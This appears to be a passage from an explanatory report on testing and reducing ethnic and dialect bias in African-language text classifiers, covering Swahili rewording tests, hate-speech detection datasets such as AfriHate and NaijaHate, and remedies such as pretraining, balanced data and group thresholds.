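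Splitting words into more tokens doesn't seem to be the main reason for such gaps. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) made nine models read reasoning problems one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. The accuracy gap widened in five models and narrowed in four. The models had still been pretrained on ordinary tokens, so the experiment only rules out the splitting of the test text as the main cause. In a separate comparison, Yang found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, also reasoned less accurately in African American English.

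### Two tests closer to African languages

In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) extended this kind of test to Nigerian Pidgin and Nigerian Standard English. They put 260 sentences into prompts about a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, then measured how likely ten models were to describe the speaker with various adjectives. For tenants, negative adjectives were about 20% more likely after Pidgin than after standard American English.

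But positive adjectives also became about 10% more likely, so only part of the change was unfavorable. The differences were only modestly larger than those from changing a trivial detail, such as whether a person liked red or blue. A language model wrote the Nigerian versions, although two native speakers checked them. The study measured the probabilities of adjectives, so it doesn't show how often a classifier would change its label.

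A study of Egyptian Arabic is a better model for a Swahili test, although it used multiple-choice exam questions instead of classification. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) replaced grammatical features of the questions with forms from either Cairo's prestigious dialect or Sa'idi, Egypt's second most spoken dialect. They also made a control version with meaningless forms of similar length to test whether errors came from Sa'idi itself or from any unusual spelling.

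When two or more features were changed, the Arabic-English model Jais 2 answered 57.2% of one set of questions correctly in the Cairo version, 53.3% in the Sa'idi version and 48.6% in the meaningless version, so Sa'idi forms reduced accuracy less than meaningless ones did. Across all three models and three sets of questions, accuracy was 0.8 to 3.9 percentage points lower in the Sa'idi version than in the Cairo version.

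The study also shows why testers should count changes in both directions. On another set, with one feature changed, the model NileChat gave wrong answers to the Sa'idi version of 35% of the questions it had answered correctly in the Cairo version, and to the Cairo version of 32% of those it had answered correctly in Sa'idi. Most of the changes were therefore instability rather than a preference for one dialect, although the first figure alone would look like severe bias.

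McNemar's test separates the two by looking only at the questions where the versions gave different results:

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Based on the published figures, NileChat answered about 779 questions correctly only in the Cairo version (b) and about 690 correctly only in the Sa'idi version (c). This is a net advantage of about 89 questions for the Cairo dialect and gives a z of 2.3. A difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

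### Running the test in Swahili

A tester could start with the Kenyan survey answers or with *RideKE* (2025), a collection of Kenyan tweets that mix English, Swahili and Sheng, labeled for sentiment and emotion. Some models have trouble with such text. In *Beyond Metrics* (2024), one model translated the word "imekuewaje" in a Kenyan message as "it's okay", and another as "has been organized".

The test would have five steps:

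1. Choose a few hundred short texts with clear meanings, and write each in plain standard Swahili.
2. Ask writers from each community to reword the texts as they would naturally put them. A list of supposed Luo or Kamba features could produce a caricature.
3. Have other speakers check, without knowing the purpose of the test, that the versions mean the same and are equally strong. "I'm a bit worried" and "I'm terrified" should get different anxiety scores.
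4. Add a control version that changes the wording in a way unrelated to any community, such as swapping two standard synonyms.
5. Run every version through the classifier with the same settings, one text at a time, and count the label changes in both directions. If the real system compares texts side by side, test that too.

Suppose that, of 500 texts, 35 get a "yes" only in the standard version and 15 get one only in the Kamba writers' version. The net change is 20 texts, or 4 percentage points, and z is 2.8, so the change is unlikely to be due to chance. If the control version produces a similar net change, the classifier is probably sensitive to rewording in general.

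Testers can also swap names, for example by replacing the Luo name Otieno with the Kikuyu name Kamau. This tests for bias against an author group, rather than a target group, only if the name is the writer's, as in a signed message. The names should also match in traits other than ethnicity. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse's *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) had six models choose between American names to complete a sentence, and found that gender, age and popularity affected the choice more than race did. If Otieno is common and its Kikuyu counterpart is rare, the tester may be measuring the effect of popularity instead of ethnicity.

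A rewording test measures how a wording changes the labels, but the gap between groups also depends on how often each group uses that wording. If the wording lowers the "yes" rate by 4 percentage points and appears in 40% of one community's texts and 10% of another's, it accounts for a gap of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 points. Detecting a gap that small by comparing texts from different people would take about 27,000 texts from each community.

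## Hate-speech detection and the ethnic groups that texts target

When a classifier looks for hate speech, a "yes" is a flag that may get a post removed. Testers can sort posts by the group they are about and compare two rates:

- miss rate = the share of hateful posts about a group that the classifier doesn't flag
- false-flag rate = the share of harmless posts about a group that the classifier flags

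The miss rate is 1 minus the true-positive rate, and the false-flag rate is the false-positive rate, both calculated separately for each target group. When the miss rate is high, attacks on a community stay online, and when the false-flag rate is high, ordinary conversation about that community is removed. A classifier that flags nearly every post containing "Luo" would miss few attacks on Luo people but would also delete news about Luo politicians.

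The main African datasets give accuracy by language or by country. They contain very little evidence about named ethnic groups.

### When an insult becomes hate speech

In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) had annotators label Nigerian tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. A tweet is hateful if it attacks people for a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender, offensive if it insults someone for another reason, and neutral otherwise. Telling someone to stop "spewing rubbish" and calling them a fool is offensive. Calling "Southerners" idiotic is about equally insulting, but it is hateful because it targets everyone from a region.

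A classifier has to use group names, because adding a name to an insult can change the correct label. But a name alone isn't hateful. If most training posts that mention Fulani people are abusive toward them, the classifier may learn to treat the word "Fulani" as a sign of hate. To prevent this, Tonneau and colleagues added 50 randomly chosen tweets about each of 12 communities to their training data.

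Researchers also disagree about which groups count as targets of hate speech. In AfriHate, the collection of tweets in 15 African languages by Muhammad and colleagues, one Yorùbá tweet is labeled hateful because it insults everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. Under NaijaHate's rules it would probably be labeled only offensive, since party membership isn't a protected characteristic. Because the rules differ, a classifier trained on one dataset can score lower on the other even when it interprets the text correctly.

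AfriHate's annotators also recorded what each hateful tweet targets, choosing from ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion and "other", but they didn't record which ethnic group. One Twi tweet compares Ewe members of a Ghanaian party to animals, but the paper gives its target as politics, so a tester who selected only the "ethnicity" tweets would miss it.

### How AfriHate's creators collected and labelled tweets

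Muhammad and colleagues searched for tweets from 2012 to 2023, mostly using lists of hateful and abusive words. They asked native speakers for words, and social media influencers asked their followers for more. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers picked all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse. For Nigerian Pidgin, the team also relabelled tweets from NaijaHate.

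Keyword searches find only some kinds of hate speech. In a random sample of Nigerian tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found that 94% of the hateful ones contained none of the keywords they used to build their first training set. A classifier can therefore do well on tweets that contain known slurs and still miss most hate speech. Keyword searches also return harmless uses of ambiguous words, such as "aboki".

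Native speakers labelled the AfriHate tweets, usually three or four people per tweet, and the majority label counted as correct. Agreement, measured with a version of kappa, ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu. With three labels, two annotators therefore gave the same label to about 64% of tweets in Somali and Tigrinya and 87% in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. These figures cover all three labels, so they don't show how well annotators agreed on hate. Only 147 of the 4,308 Zulu tweets are hateful, and annotators could have disagreed on every one of them without lowering the score much.

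### AfriHate results for the hateful class

The table shows F1 for the hateful class, multiplied by 100. The encoder is AfroXLMR-76L, whose pretraining included all 15 languages. The researchers fine-tuned it on each language separately and then on all of them together. GPT-4o's prompt included 20 labelled examples.

| Language | Hateful tweets | Encoder, one language | Encoder, all languages | GPT-4o |
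|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 147 | 68.79 | 79.55 | 67.78 |
| Yorùbá | 150 | 6.90 | 11.76 | 53.01 |
| Algerian Arabic | 162 | 27.42 | 55.95 | 71.43 |
| Xhosa | 210 | 66.23 | 71.95 | 38.46 |
| Igbo | 251 | 91.18 | 91.18 | 75.37 |
| Hausa | 343 | 80.45 | 72.83 | 40.77 |
| Somali | 388 | 30.77 | 32.94 | 44.91 |
| Twi | 443 | 61.40 | 60.18 | 54.45 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 674 | 66.98 | 68.66 | 61.09 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 1,177 | 52.82 | 49.10 | 56.67 |
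| Kinyarwanda | 1,268 | 80.87 | 78.90 | 82.01 |
| Amharic | 2,246 | 77.27 | 78.18 | 67.91 |
| Oromo | 2,293 | 81.17 | 80.11 | 72.78 |
| Tigrinya | 2,940 | 82.60 | 84.97 | 64.38 |
| Swahili | 3,974 | unclear | 88.33 | 80.49 |

In Yorùbá, the single-language encoder missed almost all the hateful tweets. It scored 6.90, which is what it would get if the test set had 100 hateful tweets and it flagged 16 tweets, only 4 of them correctly. Muhammad and colleagues put at least 100 tweets of each class in every test set, which left at most 50 hateful Yorùbá tweets to train the encoder. GPT-4o, which doesn't need a large training set for this task, scored 53.01.

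The shortage of hateful tweets can't be the whole explanation, because Zulu had even fewer and the same encoder scored 68.79. The range of targets may matter too. Ethnicity accounts for 95% of the target labels in Zulu and 98% in Igbo, where the encoder also did well, but only 41% in Yorùbá. Several dozen examples may be enough for an encoder to learn a few recurring ways of attacking one kind of target, but not many different ways of attacking many kinds.

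For Hausa the order reverses, and the encoder scores 80.45 to GPT-4o's 40.77. This is possibly because the Hausa annotators distinguished abuse from hate differently from the definitions in GPT-4o's prompt. An encoder can learn the annotators' distinction from thousands of labelled tweets. GPT-4o didn't learn it from 20 examples, and its overall Hausa score rose only from 56.9 with no examples to 58.3 with 20.

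Training on all the languages together raised the encoder's hate score in eight of the 14 languages that allow a comparison, lowered it in five and left Igbo unchanged. The average rose from 62.5 to 65.4, but Algerian Arabic alone accounts for about two-thirds of that gain. Hausa's score fell by almost eight points. The encoder scores come from a single training run each, and some test sets have only about 100 hateful tweets, so differences of a few points mean little.

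Adding examples to the prompt improved most models' scores, and the first few examples made the biggest difference. GPT-4o's score, averaged over the languages and all three classes, rose from 62.7 with no examples to 68.7 with five and 71.7 with 20. Gemma 2 27B's score rose from 37.0 to 57.4 with five examples, then by another 1.5 points with 20.

### Conflicts in AfriHate's tables

Anyone quoting AfriHate's results should know about several inconsistencies:

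- The Igbo and Swahili rows for the single-language encoder are identical in every column. They are probably Igbo's, because they nearly match the Igbo results for the encoder trained on all languages. The real Swahili figures are missing.
- The labels of the two Arabic varieties switch places. One table gives Moroccan Arabic 1,250 tweets and Algerian Arabic 4,634, and another gives the reverse. The results make more sense if Algerian Arabic is the smaller set, as in the table above.
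- The counts of targets don't fit the counts of hateful tweets. Hausa has 343 hateful tweets but only 72 target labels, while Zulu has 147 hateful tweets and 241 labels for ethnicity alone. The percentages by target are therefore rough.
- The paper calls its overall scores macro F1, but they seem to give more weight to classes with more tweets. GPT-4o's three class scores in Twi average 62.6, while its overall score is 75.9. Weighting each class by its approximate size in the test set gives almost exactly 75.9.

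The last conflict matters most to someone choosing a classifier. The single-language Yorùbá encoder's overall score of 72.35 seems respectable, but the model detects hardly any hate speech. A true macro F1, which gives the hateful class one third of the weight, would be 57.36.

### Scores on ordinary posts

Hateful posts are much rarer on social media than in these datasets. Tonneau and colleagues labelled 29,999 random Nigerian tweets for NaijaHate and found 49 hateful ones, or 0.16%. Most tweets from Nigerian users are in English (77%), with 7% in Nigerian Pidgin and about 1% each in Hausa and Yorùbá, so the results are mainly about Nigerian English.

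In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did the same for tweets posted worldwide on 21 September 2022. They labelled 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four countries, including Nigeria and Kenya, where English is also the main language on Twitter.

Both teams measured average precision, which summarises what share of a classifier's flags are correct as it flags more posts. Random guessing gets a score equal to the share of posts that are hateful, and a perfect ranking scores 100%. NaijaXLM-T is an encoder that the NaijaHate team pretrained further on 2.2 billion Nigerian tweets, and Perspective API is a widely used tool for detecting toxic comments.

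| Study and classifier | Selected posts | Random posts |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaHate, Nigeria: NaijaXLM-T | 89.3 | 33.7 |
| NaijaHate, Nigeria: GPT-3.5 | 60.3 | 3.1 |
| NaijaHate, Nigeria: Perspective API | 60.2 | 4.3 |
| HateDay, Nigeria: NaijaXLM-T | 65.7 | 30.9 |
| HateDay, Kenya: Perspective API | 31.6 | 9.1 |

NaijaHate's selected posts are those that ten classifiers scored highest, and half of them are hateful. HateDay's selected posts come from existing research datasets. The Nigerian datasets include NaijaHate, so NaijaXLM-T's training data may have included some of those posts. The Kenyan result on random posts is based on 31 hateful tweets and has a margin of error of about six points.

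Much of the drop occurs because hateful tweets are rare. Out of 100,000 random Nigerian tweets, about 160 are hateful. NaijaHate estimates that flagging the highest-scoring 1% would catch about 60% of these, or 96 tweets among 1,000 flags, so more than 90% of the flags would be wrong. On a test set that was half hateful, a classifier with the same error rates would be right on over 98% of its flags. Real test sets contain more borderline posts than this calculation assumes, but it shows why a good benchmark score doesn't justify removing posts automatically.

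The practical alternative is to have people check the flagged posts. Nigerian users wrote about 920,000 tweets a day in 2023, so checking the top 1% would mean reading about 9,200 a day and would catch 60% of the hateful tweets. Catching 76% would mean reading about 92,000 a day.

A later study casts doubt on HateDay's result for NaijaXLM-T in Nigeria. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested NaijaXLM-T and Perspective API on 30,000 random Nigerian tweets. Perspective did better, with an average precision of 5%, so NaijaXLM-T must have scored no more than that, compared with 30.9% in HateDay. The new labels follow Twitter's rules, which don't protect political groups, but this probably explains little of the gap because HateDay found relatively little political hate in Nigeria. HateDay's margin of 1.3 points is also implausibly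 small for a result based on about 60 hateful tweets. However, NaijaHate's random sample gave a similar result of 33.7%, so it remains unclear how well NaijaXLM-T works on ordinary Nigerian tweets.

The 2026 study also included GPT-5.1, a much newer model than the others. Across eight languages, none of them from sub-Saharan Africa, it caught a large share of the hate speech but also wrongly flagged many other posts.

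### Results by target group

NaijaHate's annotators recorded which community each hateful tweet attacked, but the paper leaves accuracy by target group to future work. Its random sample contains only 49 hateful tweets, too few to measure that accuracy. For example, if 10 of them were about Fulani people and a classifier found six of those, the 95% interval for the true-positive rate would run from 31% to 83%. If attacks on one group make up a fifth of all hateful tweets, a tester would need to label more than 300,000 random tweets to find 100 such attacks.

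Tonneau and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by fine-tuning the same encoder, XLM-T, on different datasets and testing each version on the random tweets. The version trained on NaijaHate reached an average precision of 22.5%, while one trained on tweets labelled only for hate against Fulani herders reached 3.3%. The researchers say the latter did poorly on other kinds of hate, such as misogyny. A model trained to detect hate against one group can miss hate against others, though the two training sets also differ in other ways.

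A third version, trained on American posts, scored 0.6%. It gave very high hate scores to tweets containing a Hausa phrase for "How are you?", because one of the words is spelled like an American slur for Jews. This mistake about the target group harms an author group, because people who greet each other in Hausa get flagged.

*HateDay* compares targets only in broad categories. It counted a hateful tweet as missed if the best classifier didn't score it in the top 1%. Political attacks made up a larger share of the missed tweets than of all hateful tweets in 10 of the 12 samples. The reverse was true of racial attacks in eight samples, so classifiers seem to detect them somewhat more easily. The racial category could still conceal a large gap in detection between, say, attacks on Igbo people and attacks on Hausa people.

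The same study suggests why some kinds of hate are harder to find. For each language or country, the researchers compared the mix of targets in existing datasets with the mix in the random tweets. Classifiers did better where the two mixes were more alike, with a correlation of 0.76. The number of labelled posts had no significant relationship with accuracy. With only twelve samples, the true correlation could plausibly be as low as 0.33. But if the pattern is real, collecting more posts about groups that datasets already cover won't do much to improve detection of hate against other groups.

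Many of the wrongly flagged posts were merely offensive, and others quoted or reported someone else's hate. If people from an attacked community often share hateful posts to protest against them, a classifier could silence the people it is supposed to protect. A tester can check for this by including quotations of hate and replies to it among the harmless posts about each group.

### Swapping the name of the group

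An identity-swap test works like the rewording tests for dialect, but it changes only the name of the group in a sentence. A classifier should label "Many Igbo traders have shops on this street" as harmless, and the label should stay the same when "Fulani" or "Yoruba" replaces "Igbo". A second set of clearly hateful sentences tests whether the classifier misses attacks on some groups more than on others.

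Suppose a classifier labels two versions of 200 harmless sentences, one mentioning Fulani people and the other Igbo people. It wrongly flags 16 of the Fulani versions (8%) and 6 of the Igbo versions (3%), a gap of 5 percentage points. It flags 4 sentences in both versions, so the name changes the label of 14 sentences, with 12 flagged only in the Fulani version and 2 only in the Igbo version. If neither name were more likely to trigger a flag, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

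Swapping one ethnic group's name for another does not work in every test sentence. A stereotype about one group may make no sense about another, so the new sentence can be odd instead of hateful. In Nigeria, "herdsmen" refers only to Fulani herders and has no Yoruba counterpart. Some insults combine a community's name with another word, and swapping the name produces a word that nobody uses. Swap tests therefore work best for plain sentences and generic insults, and testers need real posts to find errors on hate speech specific to each community. Native speakers should also check that each sentence is equally natural with each name.

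Sentences written for a test are usually easier to classify than real posts. In HateDay, classifiers averaged 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences written to test particular weaknesses, and 9.4% on random tweets. A test that swaps names in a sentence can show that a name changes the label, but its error rates are a poor estimate of how often the classifier will be wrong on a real platform.

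### Stereotype tests

*AfriStereo* (2025) measures a related bias by testing whether a language model prefers each stereotype to a statement that contradicts it. The stereotypes were collected in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria, and some are about ethnic groups.

Such a preference could make a model more likely to miss posts that repeat a stereotype, but having learned the stereotype might also help the model recognise the attack. AfriStereo doesn't demonstrate a link between the preference and classification errors, because its test never has the models label posts as hateful or harmless. Researchers could look for a link by running the same models on hateful and harmless posts about each group and checking whether the models with the strongest stereotype preferences also have the largest gaps between groups in miss rates or false-flag rates.

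### A Nigerian experiment that relied on a classifier

Programmes can also use a classifier to identify people as sources of hate. Jahani, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Celebrity messages reduce online hate and limit its spread*, used NaijaXLM-T to choose Nigerian users of X, formerly Twitter, for an experiment. Each user had written, shared or liked two or more posts that the classifier scored above 0.9 for hate and above 0.5 for targeting an ethnic group. The researchers showed some of these users a video in which Nigerian celebrities from several ethnic groups asked people to stop posting ethnic hate.

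The researchers checked a random sample of 50 eligible users by hand and found that about 80% had clearly engaged in ethnic hate. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. If it was 80% among the 73,136 users in the final analysis, the classifier had selected about 14,600 people who hadn't clearly done so. At worst, they were shown an unnecessary video, but the same error rate would be much more serious if a platform suspended accounts.

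The review covers only users whom the classifier selected, so it can't show how many hateful users the classifier missed. It also doesn't show whether the mistakes fell more heavily on people who wrote about particular groups. Very active users were probably more likely to be wrongly flagged. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless post in 10,000, someone with 500 posts has about a 0.1% chance of getting at least two wrong flags, while someone with 10,000 posts has a 26% chance.

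The experiment used the same classifier, NaijaXLM-T, to measure the outcome. During the campaign, users assigned to see the video posted 2.5% less hate than the control group and 4.6% fewer posts overall. The difference between the two declines wasn't statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that the remaining posts became less hateful. If NaijaXLM-T sometimes flags harmless posts that mention an ethnic group, part of the measured decline in hate could be a decline in ordinary talk about ethnic groups. Jahani and colleagues got similar results with other score thresholds, but this doesn't rule out the problem, because the classifier may give very high scores to harmless posts that name a group. A better check would be to have people label a random sample of flagged posts from both the video and control groups, sorted by the ethnic group mentioned.

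## Reducing a gap and reporting what remains

A remedy has to fit the cause of the gap. Training on more Swahili text may help a model that performs poorly on Swahili, but it won't correct the labels of annotators who mistook one community's jokes for insults. Researchers have tested some remedies on African languages, and others only on English or on tasks other than text classification.

| Cause | Remedy | Tested on |
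|---|---|---|
| Too little text in the language | Further pretraining | African languages |
| Too few labelled examples | More labels, or labels borrowed from other languages | African languages |
| A link between group and label in the training data | Balanced data, or a penalty for unequal errors | English |
| Poorly chosen examples in the prompt | Choosing examples by group | English |
| A classifier that reacts to dialect | Training that hides dialect | American English |
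| Scores too low or too high for one group | A separate threshold for each group | American credit scores |
| Errors that depend on context the classifier lacks | Human review | English, Spanish, German and French |

The African tests measured accuracy by language, so they don't show whether a remedy narrows a gap between ethnic groups that write the same language.

### More text in the language

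If a model has seen little text in a language, developers can continue its pretraining on more text in that language. *AfriqueLLM* did this for several downloadable models, using about 26 billion tokens and up to 64 high-end processors. Most of the tokens were ordinary text in 20 African languages. The paper also added some English, French, Portuguese and Arabic so that the models wouldn't forget those languages, and tried adding computer code, maths and machine-translated text.

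The only classification task in their comparison of these mixtures was inference, where guessing would score 33. The average accuracies in African languages were:

| Model | Before | After, ordinary text only | After, with code, maths and translated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.8 | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.8 | 45.2 | 44.6 |

Both models improved, but from very low scores. The additions raised maths scores but not inference scores. GPT-4o averaged about 64 on the same kind of test with different prompts, so a developer who can use a stronger model may gain more by switching than by pretraining.

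The kind of text matters too. *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) reports that further pretraining the encoder AfroXLMR on African posts from X and on news raised F1 on sentiment, emotion and hate speech by between 1% and 30% across 19 languages. Because the gain varies so much, a developer needs to measure it in the language they plan to use.

Developers must also decide how much text from each language to include. In October 2026, Data Science for Social Impact announced experiments with a "temper" setting, meant to stop Afrikaans and Swahili from dominating its AfirkaLLM text. The usual method is to sample each language in proportion to its size raised to a power below 1. With a power of 0.5, a language with 100 times as much text as another supplies only ten times as many training tokens. If the total number of tokens is fixed, each extra token in a rare language replaces one in a common language,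 so testers should check accuracy in both.

Training a model on more Swahili text does not necessarily help all Swahili writers equally. SwahBERT was trained on Swahili text, yet it produced the largest gap between groups in the Kenyan study.

### More labelled examples

*How Many Labels Does a Language Need?* (Vangala, Peddi and colleagues, 2026) measures how accuracy grows with the number of labelled texts when classifying news topics in 16 languages and tweet sentiment in 12. Its classifier learns weights for short letter sequences and trains in seconds on an ordinary computer.

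They also tried "pooling", which means adding all the labelled texts from the other languages to the training data. These are some of the macro F1 scores on news topics, multiplied by 100, without and with pooling:

| Language | 100 labels | 400 labels | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingala | 50.3 / 66.4 | 66.6 / 75.3 | 71.5 / 75.4 |
| Swahili | 47.7 / 65.6 | 69.0 / 71.7 | 79.6 / 78.7 |
| Hausa | 73.6 / 69.6 | 83.7 / 80.2 | 87.7 / 84.6 |

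Pooling texts from other languages raised the score by an average of 20 points with 25 labels and by almost nothing with 800. With all the labels, it lowered the score in nine of the 16 languages, and in Hausa it was already harmful at 100 labels. The classifier learns from the other languages' texts which letter sequences suggest which topics, and this helps until it has enough examples in the target language to learn that language's own usage.

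Labels from another language are rarely enough on their own. Compared with always choosing the most common label, a classifier trained on one language and tested on another typically improved only 13% as much as one trained on the test language, and only 4% as much for sentiment. The exceptions were mostly pairs of languages that share words or a script. Training on English news labels gave 92% of the improvement for Nigerian Pidgin, and training on Tigrinya labels gave 68% for Amharic.

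For news topics, 400 local labels brought the average language to 90% of its best score. Vangala and colleagues estimate that one annotator can label 500 news texts in a working day, so collecting 400 labels is feasible for many teams. Sentiment classification needs thousands of labels, and in 11 of the 12 languages the scores were still rising when the data ran out.

Pretrained models can reduce that need. On Setswana sentiment, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that fine-tuning raised three encoders' macro F1 by 29 to 43 points. The best encoder scored 53.6, but GPT-5 scored 62.2 with only a few examples in its prompt.

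Nobody seems to have asked the same question about ethnic groups, such as whether labelled answers from Kikuyu writers can stand in for answers from Kamba writers. Researchers could run a small test with the Kenyan data by training three classifiers on the same total number of answers, including 0, 90 and 180 Kamba answers respectively, and comparing their results for Kamba respondents.

### Balancing the data, and why that may not be enough

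A developer can balance training data by collecting the same number of texts from each group, or by making sure "yes" labels are equally common in each group's texts. Equal numbers of texts alone don't prevent the skew that Liu and colleagues created deliberately, because one group's texts can still be mostly labeled "no".

An English experiment suggests that a gap may remain even when training data is balanced by both sentiment and dialect. In *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models*, Aguirre, Sasse and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERTweet, an encoder for English tweets, to classify tweets as happy or sad, using 40,000 tweets for each combination of sentiment and dialect. The true-positive rates for African American English and Standard American English still differed by 16 points.

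The researchers then trained a second version with a penalty for unequal true-positive rates. They did the same for classifying toxic posts, grouped by the race each post targets, and for predicting occupations from biographies, grouped by gender.

| Task | Macro F1 without / with penalty | Largest gap without / with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet sentiment, by dialect | 76.6 / 76.5 | 16.1 / 11.3 |
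| Toxic posts, by race of target | 72.7 / 73.2 | 60.0 / 13.1 |
| Occupations, by gender | 79.6 / 77.5 | 8.8 / 8.0 |

The penalty made a large difference on toxic posts but a small one elsewhere. The 60-point figure compares the two races with the most different results, so a race with few posts could have inflated it. Still, this is one of the more promising remedies to try in Swahili, because the developer needs to know people's ethnic groups only during training and testing, not when the classifier is in use.

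### Choosing examples for the prompt

Prompted models usually come ready-made, so developers can't add a training penalty, but they can choose the worked examples. Aguirre and colleagues tested 12 models on the same three tasks with no examples and with ten examples chosen in several ways. "Same-group" examples came from the group that the test text belonged to, and "representative" sets included every group. The average gaps between the groups with the highest and lowest true-positive rates, in percentage points, were:

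| Examples | Toxic posts | Occupations | Tweet sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Random | 21.1 | 11.8 | 2.9 |
| Most similar in meaning | 22.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| Same-group | 20.0 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Representative | 17.8 | 10.4 | 3.2 |

Aguirre and colleagues conclude that same-group examples worked worst overall, but their fairness averages support this only on tweet sentiment. Representative sets did better than same-group examples on all three tasks, though by less than a point on occupations. They are also more practical because the developer doesn't need to know who wrote each new text.

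Giving a classifier examples can raise its accuracy but also widen its fairness gap. With ten random examples, GPT-3.5's F1 on toxic posts rose from 61.3 to 69.1, while its gap grew from 14 to 20 points.

The smallest gaps often came from models that performed poorly. With same-group examples, the model UL2 had no gap on toxic posts, but its F1 was 44.4, slightly worse than random guessing. In one setting, when the researchers told Alpaca-13B the gender of the person in each biography, its F1 rose from 2 to 80 and a 19-point gap appeared where there had been none. The model was more useful with that information, even for the group it served less well.

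All these models date from 2023 or earlier and all the texts are in English, so the particular rankings may not hold for a current model classifying Swahili text.

### Hiding dialect from the classifier

An older approach tries to stop the classifier from noticing dialect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained an encoder together with two small programs. One used the encoder's output to predict whether a tweet was abusive, and the other, called the adversary, used it to guess whether the tweet was in African American English. The researchers alternated between improving the adversary and adjusting the rest to minimise:

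0.05 × error in predicting abuse + 0.95 × distance of the adversary's guess from 50%

An encoder that gets the second part to zero has left the adversary with nothing better than a coin toss.

The results depended on the training data. With one set of tweets, the share of harmless tweets in African American English that the classifier labeled abusive or offensive fell from 20.9% to 17.7%, and overall accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. With another set, the share rose from 38.3% to 42.6%.

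Xia and colleagues point out that in the second set, annotators had labeled 97% of the tweets in African American English toxic. That left only 49 harmless ones to test, so the rise amounts to about two tweets. But the error rate also rose slightly, from 23.7% to 24.3%, on a separate collection of 20,000 tweets that the researchers assumed were all harmless. A more likely explanation than the small sample is that when nearly every training tweet in a dialect has the same label, the encoder can't discard information about the dialect without also discarding information about abuse.

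The paper gives false-positive rates only for African American English. If the rate for other tweets fell just as much, the gap between dialects stayed the same.

Anyone trying this in Swahili would first need to label which answers contain, for example, Kamba features. Xia and colleagues used existing software to infer dialect, but comparable software may not exist for the Swahili of Kenyan communities.

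### A false remedy

Suppose a classifier guesses. It says "yes" at random to 50% of a group of 242 people, half of whom should get a "yes", and to 60% of everyone else. The developer raises the group's rate to 60%. On average, this happens:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group labelled "yes" | 121 | 145.2 |
| Correct "yes" labels | 60.5 | 72.6 |
| Wrong "yes" labels | 60.5 | 72.6 |
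| Accuracy in the group | 50% | 50% |
| Ratio to the other groups' rate | 0.83 | 1.00 |

The ratio now shows parity, but the classifier is still no better than guessing. It finds 12 more of the people it should find and wrongly labels 12 others. Kamba respondents' numeracy results in the Kenyan study are close to this case, because the two models with uneven ratios were barely better than guessing. Equalising their rates would have removed the published disparity without making the labels any more useful to Kamba respondents.

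A developer can catch this by comparing the group's error rates and AUC before and after the change. If the AUC is near 0.5, moving the threshold can't help.

### Separate thresholds for each group

Lowering the threshold for a group helps when a classifier ranks that group's texts well but scores them all too low. Suppose urgent messages from one community score 0.6 and 0.4, and its other messages score 0.3 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 misses one of the two urgent messages. A threshold of 0.35 for that community finds both and adds no false alarms. Hardt, Price and Srebro demonstrated the method on American credit scores in 2016. The method needs no retraining, but it works only with classifiers that give scores.

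The argument for using ethnicity to set thresholds is that applying the same threshold to every score treats patients unequally. If the classifier underrates one community's messages, a patient from that community has to be in more danger than other patients before a nurse responds. Ignoring ethnicity doesn't make the system neutral, because its errors already differ by ethnic group.

Opponents can object that two patients who send the same words would be treated differently because of their ethnic group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 reflects the same concern in US hiring, the field that produced the four-fifths rule. It forbids employers to use different cutoff scores by race or national origin on employment tests.

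Using a separate threshold for each ethnic group also raises practical problems. The service must collect the ethnic group of everyone who writes in, whereas a fairness test needs it only for a few hundred volunteers. Legal limits on sensitive data then apply to the running service as well as the test, and a leaked list of patients by ethnicity could do far more harm than the original gap. There is no obvious threshold for someone whose parents come from two communities or who declines to give their ethnicity.

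Small groups also make the right threshold hard to find. If 121 Kamba respondents should get a "yes" and the classifier correctly labels 70% of them, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. A developer who picks the threshold that works best on those people needs to test it on different people, because testing it on the same ones will overstate how well it works.

Much of the disagreement about separate thresholds depends on whether scores really are shifted between groups and what happens after a "yes" classification. Separate thresholds may be justified if a "yes" brings help, the shift is large and stable, and patients have already chosen to give their ethnic group. They are much harder to defend for removing posts, because one community's users would lose posts that another's could keep.

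Often there is a way to avoid the choice. Suppose a classifier finds 90% of urgent messages from one community and 70% from another. Lowering the threshold for everyone might raise those rates to 96% and 85%, narrowing the gap from 20 percentage points to 11. Nurses would read more messages that aren't urgent, but nobody would have to state their ethnic group.

### Human review

Human reviewers may understand a joke or a local word that the classifier gets wrong. How much their review reduces a gap depends on which texts they see.

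Suppose two communities each send 100 urgent messages, and the classifier flags 90 of the first community's and 70 of the second's. If nurses read only flagged messages, they can discard false alarms but never see the urgent messages the classifier missed, so the gap stays at 20 points. If they also read messages that scored just below the threshold, and find 5 more urgent ones from the first community and 20 from the second, the totals rise to 95 and 90 and the gap falls to 5 points.

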